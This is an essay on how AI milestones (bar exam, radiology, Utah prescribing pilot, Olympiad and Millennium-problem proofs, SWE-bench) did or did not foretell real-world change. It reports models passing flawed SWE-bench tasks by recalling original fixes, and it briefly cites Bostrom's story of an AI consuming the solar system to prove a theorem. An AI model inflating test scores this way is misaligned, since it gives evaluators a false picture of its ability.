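Lawyers could use GPT-4 before the public knew that it had passed the bar exam, whereas benchmark results usually come before deployment. Casetext, a legal technology company that helped run the test, had already launched an assistant for lawyers called CoCounsel, and LawNext (2023) reported that the company had confirmed CoCounsel ran on GPT-4. Casetext also had a commercial interest in a good result.

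The use of AI in legal work has spread quickly since then. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report finding that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. In a summer 2026 survey, 96 percent of summer associates, the law students whom firms hire for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Some law schools have restricted AI, and Berkeley now bars it from most coursework.

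These figures show that deployment is well advanced, but someone who asks a chatbot to tidy one email counts the same as someone who has it draft every contract. They also do not measure accuracy or employment. Firms were evidently still hiring students in 2026, but the survey does not show whether they hired fewer than before. No one had agreed on a date by which the bar exam result should have changed legal work, so it is too early to call the result a false alarm about lawyers' jobs.

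Court records give some evidence about mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

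The decline is encouraging, especially if more lawyers were using AI meanwhile. But the counts for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and nobody knows how many court filings used AI, so the count cannot give an error rate. As Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains, the count also leaves out fake citations that no court has ruled on. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the total is a poor measure of how lawyers use AI. Hicks warns of arguments that quietly hurt the client, which the count also misses because a judge has no reason to write a decision about them.

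### The public did not wait for the exam

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bommarito and Katz noted reports of more than a million sign-ups within six days, and Katz and colleagues later cited a figure of more than 100 million users in the first 100 days. GPT-4's bar exam result came a few days after those 100 days. The version of ChatGPT those users had would have failed the exam by around 50 points, and Martínez put its underlying model at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

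Anyone who in 2020 was waiting for a bar exam pass as the sign that language models were about to reach the general public would therefore have had no warning. The Turing test would have been an even later sign, since GPT-4.5's result came more than two years after ChatGPT's release. As with machine translation, people found a system useful long before it could match a professional, because tasks such as helping with a letter don't require the ability to qualify as a lawyer.

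The exam could have given an earlier warning if people had tracked failing scores. Katz and colleagues also gave the multiple-choice questions to older models, and some of the smaller ones did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-3, which OpenAI first released in 2020, scored 34 percent, GPT-3.5 averaged 45 percent, and GPT-4 reached 76 percent. A researcher who had regularly given the exam to new models from 2020 could have seen scores rising before ChatGPT appeared. But someone would have needed a reason to give a lawyers' exam to a program that was certain to fail it, and Bommarito and Katz published their test of GPT-3.5 only after ChatGPT was famous.

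## Reading medical scans and replacing doctors

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would outperform them within five years. According to the data science podcast Data Skeptic, he also allowed that "it might be ten years". He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

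The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that the two other AI researchers on stage did not object, and he too found the argument compelling. Looking back, Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic work from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn, but whether hospitals would still need radiologists also depended on insurers, regulators and the other work radiologists do.

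### Better than radiologists at what?

A result that seemed to support Hinton came within about a year. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, by Deena Mousa, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. Hinton's prediction came true years early if he meant only that a network would outscore people at finding a particular disease in a fixed set of images.

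But a radiologist usually has to notice whatever is wrong with a scan, including things nobody asked about. In 2025, when Mousa was writing, most models could be used for only one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan showed broken ribs. To cover even a modest part of a day's work with AI, a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of models. About 60 percent of the models were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which accounted for only a minority of American scans. By this stricter standard, Hinton's five-year prediction was wrong, and his ten-year fallback had not come true by the ninth year.

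In May 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. That may be what he meant about accuracy, but it removes the basis for his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals would still need them to work with the AI.

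### From the test set to the hospital

A model that does well on one hospital's images may do much worse on another's. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently. Developers often don't check for this. Among the 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital.

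Test images also tend to be easier than those in clinical practice. Developers usually keep scans on which two or three experts agree and leave out blurred, dark or badly angled ones, so a benchmark contains many cases that doctors already get right. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks in the image.

Doctors may also work differently when a program is helping them. This became clear in the United States with computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists were more accurate with it than without it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, started paying extra for its use in 2001. By 2010 radiologists were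 using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms.

The software did not help patients. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, the seven clinics that adopted it performed 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer than before. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without them found 68 percent. The difference was largest for cancers the program had missed, so many specialists had apparently assumed that unmarked films were clear. Medicare stopped the extra payment for the software in 2018.

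Computer-aided detection went from approval to broad use in 12 years, faster than the 20 years Rodney Brooks typically allows for software. Medicare payments helped spread it even though it did not work, so broad use is weak evidence of benefit when someone other than the user pays.

The number of approved devices is even weaker evidence. In December 2025 the FDA's list included 1,039 AI tools for medical imaging, nearly 80 percent of all its AI devices, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). Few of their makers had to show that patients did better. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 96 percent of AI devices in all specialties went through a streamlined process. Mousa explains that the maker of a tool that assists a doctor only has to match a product already on the market.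 According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers could link only 0.3 percent of the radiology tools, or about three, to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that newer AI helps comes from mammography, where computer-aided detection had failed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

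In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI highlighting suspicious areas. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the number of cancers in each group.

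| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, because these are often more aggressive and harder to treat. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI than with a second radiologist, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer such cancers to 18 percent more, so the trial does not show that AI was better on this measure. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 percent worse, and they narrowly succeeded.

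AI-supported screening found a significantly larger share of cancers, with no more false alarms. It found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up during the two-year follow-up. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so without AI many of the extra ones would probably have been found after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may save a woman's life, or it may lead to treatment she did not need. The trial's lead author, Kristina Lång, wants to follow the same women through later screenings, which should help show how common each outcome is.

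The saving in labour is clearer. Interim results from 2023 showed that radiologists had to do 44 percent fewer readings. This is close to the limit, because a method that keeps one radiologist on every mammogram can remove at most half of the readings. American clinics would save much less, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there. Gommers and colleagues also tested only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists.

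The trial's full results came 28 years after the FDA approved the first computer aid for mammograms and eight or nine years after CheXNet, which read chest X-rays instead. The trial took almost five years because researchers had to recruit 100,000 women and then wait two years to see who developed cancer, and better software cannot shorten that wait. The delay also means that the best evidence available in 2026 is about a program from 2021.

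### Radiologists' jobs

Hinton's claim about jobs was wrong. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days. Doctors who started the five or six years of training in 2016 would have finished in time for this shortage. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025.

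Payment rules and insurance explain part of this. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and many insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. They worry that one faulty program could harm many patients.

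A manufacturer can solve the insurance problem by accepting the risk itself. Digital Diagnostics does this for IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. But the company covers clinics only when the patient is an adult not previously diagnosed with such damage and the photographs are of good quality. The program must reject poor images and refer those patients to a specialist.

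Radiologists also do much more than read scans. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and talking to patients. If AI halved the time spent on reading, the work per scan would fall by 18 percent. American caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, which would have more than offset this reduction if the other work grew in proportion. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read images. For them, halving reading time would have left over a third less work even after the growth in caseloads, so the argument depends heavily on the 2012 figure.

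Faster reading may increase demand for scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans, and no radiologist lost a job. In the United States, imaging per insured patient grew by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, as doctors who could get results sooner ordered more scans.

So far, AI has saved many radiologists little time. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports on a 2025 census in which 75 percent of British radiology departments used AI. The most effective use was drafting reports, but only 24 percent of departments said this had reduced their workload. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow work down because someone has to check whether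 each finding is real. Antonopoulos describes better results at a network of 20 imaging centres, where reports came back 16 percent sooner for knee scans and 33 percent sooner for X-rays of injuries, though a faster report does not necessarily take less of a doctor's time.

Gans argues that radiology's record should reassure other workers, because if AI has not displaced people in a job that looked so exposed, it is less likely to displace them elsewhere. But this argument holds only if radiologists had no other protection, and payment rules and insurers were protecting them. The reader who questioned the 2012 figure also pointed out that software developers have no such protection. A programmer reassured by radiologists' pay could therefore miss a real threat to their own job.

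The rules that protect radiologists' jobs may not last. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said he was ready to replace some radiologists with AI once regulations allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system*. If the rules change, hospitals' hiring will show how much of the demand for radiologists depended on the old rules.

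### The AI doctor

No system in use does everything Etzioni asked of his AI doctor, which had to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues.

Interviewing patients is probably the closest to being solved. In a 2025 Google study, the company's chatbot AMIE and primary care doctors exchanged typed messages with actors playing patients. Specialists who reviewed the conversations rated AMIE higher on most measures, including diagnostic accuracy. Typing put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they normally see and examine their patients. Actors with prepared cases also give coherent histories, which confused or frightened patients may not.

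In a 2026 survey described in AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*, 81 percent of American physicians used AI at work, up from 38 percent in 2023. They most commonly used it to summarise research and write clinical notes, so a milestone based on diagnosing patients would not have captured this change.

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI make treatment decisions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the price as $4.99 a month and up. A patient photographs their face and answers questions about their medical history, and the app scores the severity of the acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out three stages of oversight:

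1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily.
3. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

The AI in Utah's acne pilot can choose only from topical treatments approved in advance. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that it sends severe or complicated cases to a human doctor. Etzioni wanted an AI doctor to handle those cases, so the pilot falls short of his canary, much as a limited driverless taxi service falls short of his canary for self-driving cars.

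Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians agree with one another about mild acne, which may be nearly always. Such a comparison is available for Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Early state data show that reviewers agreed with that AI as often as they agreed with each other. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

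The law is also unsettled. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. In July, before the acne pilot began, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it would not intervene in the renewal programme.

The acne pilot is too small to reveal rare harms before supervision loosens. Even if doctors find no serious mistake among the 500 patients in the second stage, they could be 95 percent confident only that the rate of such mistakes is below 0.6 percent, by the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for self-driving cars. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but regulators would need a much longer record for a drug that can kill, and they could get it only by letting an AI prescribe the drug to many more patients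 under close supervision.

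## Olympiad mathematics and research mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without a clinical trial, and a wrong proof does not harm patients. AI went from a gold-medal score in a mathematics contest for school students to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months.

### What a gold medal requires

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in 1959, is a yearly contest for the world's best school students. Its *Regulations* (2025) give contestants four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, without books or calculators. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Normally at most half the contestants win medals, in a ratio of about one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so roughly one in twelve wins gold.

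Olympiad problems need no calculus, but they need a proof and often an unexpected idea. Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* gives an example from 1987. Contestants had to show that for every whole number n ≥ 3, there are n points in the plane such that the distance between any two is irrational and any three form a triangle with rational area. One solution uses the points (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on, along the curve y = x². The distance between points i and j is then |i − j| × √(1 + (i + j)²), which is irrational because adding 1 to a positive square never gives another square. No three of the points lie on a line, so any three form a triangle, and its area is rational because the coordinates are whole numbers. A strong student could spend hours without finding this idea, though a reader can check it in minutes.

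In September 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019) publicly challenged researchers to build an AI system that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Daniel Selsam, a founder of the challenge, told Quanta Magazine that Olympiad problems were the hardest that smart people could learn to solve somewhat reliably. Among people, success in the contest also predicts success in research. According to the AIMO Prize, a later competition for AI systems, gold medallists are 50 times more likely than a typical Cambridge PhD graduate to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. As with the bar exam, this link between abilities may not hold for machines.

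The IMO Grand Challenge proposed that the AI receive each problem and write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that de Moura created. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Nobody then has to read the proof to trust it, but people still have to check that the code states the intended theorem. The organisers also wanted developers to release the AI as open source before the contest. In 2020 de Moura thought Lean would "probably get a zero".

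### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher concerned with the dangers of AI, disagreed in public about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of a gold in at least one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years at 4 percent, and the chance of a silver or bronze medal at perhaps 20 percent.

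Christiano wrote beforehand that an AI winning gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, from 25 to about 40 percent. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. Yudkowsky gave a probability for gold but didn't list how it would change his views. Christiano thought that gold would lend some support to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

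The two forecasts also determined how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it did not happen, the observer should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92 ÷ 84). Christiano later called even this too strong, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

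Christiano also argued that a surprise in theorem proving would be weak evidence about fields where companies were already spending heavily, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic importance. He also worried that an AI could win gold by luck, since solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough and some contests contain several problems that suit a computer.

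### Gold in July 2025

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into Lean and similar languages, and the systems then ran for two to three days. Two former Olympiad gold medallists marked the proofs, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that in July 2025 a Google large language model solved five of the six problems within the time limit, for 35 points. It needed no translators because it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google had trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. IMO coordinators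 marked the proofs by the criteria they use for students. They confirmed the answers but did not examine the system.

OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model of its own. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes the company as saying that the model worked under contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. OpenAI had not joined the official marking, and *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher and a former OpenAI executive questioned the claim. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI also said it had used general-purpose techniques instead of building a model for the Olympiad.

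Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. But neither company had met the Grand Challenge's rules, because both kept their models private and neither used Lean, so the best-known declaration of this milestone remained unmet on the day that almost everyone else considered it reached. The organisers had required Lean to make marking unambiguous, and had not expected the human markers to mark the proofs. In a forum discussion started by Thaman (2025), *gdm claims gold medal*, one participant suggested relaxing the rules to fit the spirit of the challenge. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the Grand Challenge team, answered that the whole intent had been to promote Lean-style software and open-source methods.

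Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little new ability. The five solved problems rated 25 or less on a difficulty scale devised by the coach of the American team. An earlier version of Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which rated 50. That problem was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his 4 percent forecast was more accurate than his 8 percent one. Epoch AI did credit the models with greater reliability, since they had one attempt at each proof and their proofs of the five solved problems had no logical gaps.

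That reading of the score was sensible, but the conclusion that research mathematics was still far away would have proved wrong within fourteen months.

### The results of 2026

| Date | Result | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | OpenAI's model settles the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry | Not a Millennium problem, but the first fairly famous one to fall to a language model |
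| September 8 | OpenAI proves that fluid flow can blow up under a smooth outside force | Disputed |
| October 26 | OpenAI's AI refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis | None in finding the core of Anthropic's separate refutation |
| November 20 | Proofs of blow-up with no outside force | Three mathematicians, with heavy use of AI |
| November 20 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician guided the approach |

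The September result solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents found their proof in 88 hours.

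Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had already been extending a promising approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that the approach adds small, rapid ripples to a slower flow, which amplifies them until they dominate the flow. The next round adds finer ripples to those. With AI's help, Alpöge and Buckmaster had used the approach to prove blow-up under a smooth force for several related equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen the work.

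In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Euler proof exists in both human-readable form and Lean.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every method takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn). The new algorithm disproves this because the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with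 a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and now lack support. The P versus NP problem, which asks whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of n, remains open.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. Apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understood, it says that the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. This implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x × ln x. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. By Alpöge's account, the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting was human, and Claude got far ahead near the end. Alpöge released the proof before mastering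 all the mathematics in it.

The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could have refereed by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after establishing four things:

1. Experts had vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Lean's shared library.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
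3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof also covers a wider family of functions and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, again written with Claude, and it passed the same kinds of check. There is still no complete explanation for human readers. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft, relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

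A person may also have solved the problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians are examining a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI and had shown it to others months earlier. Four Millennium problems remain open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills mass gap.

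### What forecasters had expected

In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts were 35 years for AI to win the Putnam competition, the leading mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and 50 years for it to prove theorems fit for top journals. The researchers therefore expected a gap of fifteen years between contests and research. The actual gap was little more than a year, if the Olympiad is accepted in place of the Putnam and a theorem counts even when a person guided the proof.

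Specialists were still cautious after the gold medals. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. Their median probabilities were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about a year after the survey.

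Events with a 10 percent chance do sometimes happen, and the experts disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 above 81 percent and another quarter put it below 30 percent. Optimists cited the Olympiad medals and a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". His estimate was off by only a few months, though a rival solved one first. Pessimists answered that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some also pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years before awarding a prize. That delay is unrelated to what AI can do, so anyone who lowered their forecast because of it was partly predicting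 when the prize would be awarded.

The September proof did not change expectations much. Williams reports that superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been exceptionally accurate, gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Why the gap was short

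A developer can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works, because a checker can easily reject the rest. A taxi company can't do this, because a car's wrong turn has already happened by the time anyone notices it. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, made a similar point to Scientific American, saying that mathematics is a good proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct much more easily than on whether a poem is good.

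A proof also has to succeed only once, so a single demonstration is already the finished product, whereas a self-driving car must handle the same junction safely every day. The Riemann proof required no fleet of vehicles or regulator's permission, and volunteers verified it in a day on computers they already had.

Easy checking probably shortened the time between a model becoming good enough and everyone else accepting the result, but it does not explain why the ability arrived when it did. Lean dates from 2013, and seven years later systems using it were still nowhere near an Olympiad medal. The 2025 models won gold without Lean. Human markers, who share clear standards for what counts as a proof, graded their work.

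A kernel also checks only that a theorem is true. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value such problems largely for the ideas they develop while working on them, and they can learn very little from a 17-million-line file until somebody extracts its ideas.

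### What use has followed

The theorems have had little economic effect so far. Tao wrote that engineers and weather forecasters already know the limits of their fluid simulations, and that a proof of blow-up would not radically change those simulations. Mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, so its proof mostly confirms what they already believed. The 3-SAT result describes how running time grows for very large inputs, and an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can still be slower on every problem anyone needs to solve. Christiano's remark that theorem proving matters little economically has held up better than his forecast.

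Any larger effect would have to come from the models, if the ability that produced these proofs is useful elsewhere. After the November announcement, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said that people had named it in advance. The example Williams gives is from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. That story is about a machine that pursues a goal too far. Bostrom does not say in it that a proof would mean such a machine is near, or how soon one would follow.

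Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that models which can solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. Two weeks of evidence is too little to decide between these views. The 2025 medals may be slightly more informative than the 2026 theorems, because the models wrote the 2025 proofs in ordinary language, without a program to flag their mistakes. Epoch AI thought the same reliability might extend to other work that people can judge but computers cannot check.

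## Programming tests, paid work and AI research

Programmers can test much of their work by running it, which makes programming more like mathematics than most paid work is. But a successful run doesn't show whether a change was worth making or whether colleagues will understand the code next year.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 with the creators of an earlier version, became the standard benchmark for AI programming. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each is based on a problem that a user reported and a programmer fixed. The AI model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the code. A grading program then runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model solved the problem. Tests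 in the second group passed both before and after, so they check whether the model's edits broke anything else.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI discarded 68 percent of them, mostly because the task description was too vague or the tests would reject correct answers. The 500 tasks it kept are small. The developers judged that 196 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

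| Date | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o |
| Early 2025 | 40–52% | Leading models |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | Best at the time |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | Best at the time |
| By June 2026 | 93.9% | Claude Mythos Preview |

The last score comes from CodingFleet's *AI Coding Progress Tracker*. Some of the rise is due to better software around the models, which lets them open files and run commands. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch upgraded its setup in February 2026.

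The top scores are also suspiciously high. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. They found that about 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. A model that solved all the benchmark's other tasks would score about 84 percent. To reach 93.9 percent, it would also have to pass around 50 of the flawed ones.

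Memory is one way to do that. In a task from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem report did not mention. GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the reports. Django accounts for 231 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, by the programmer Simon Willison's count.

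OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, some because their tests accepted incomplete fixes, and withdrew its recommendation.

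Even a sound test does not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them, so METR scaled the results to count 68 percent as 100. After that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

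The newest model in METR's study dates from late 2025, and none of the models had a chance to revise its work after criticism, as a programmer would. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. But models still struggled with code quality in July 2026, when Snorkel AI (2026) reported that the three best models tied at 34.7 percent on a different test that also measures code quality.

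The rise from 33 to about 75 percent was useful evidence that models were learning to program. Later gains are much weaker evidence, and no score on this benchmark could show how much programmers' work would change.

### Who writes the code

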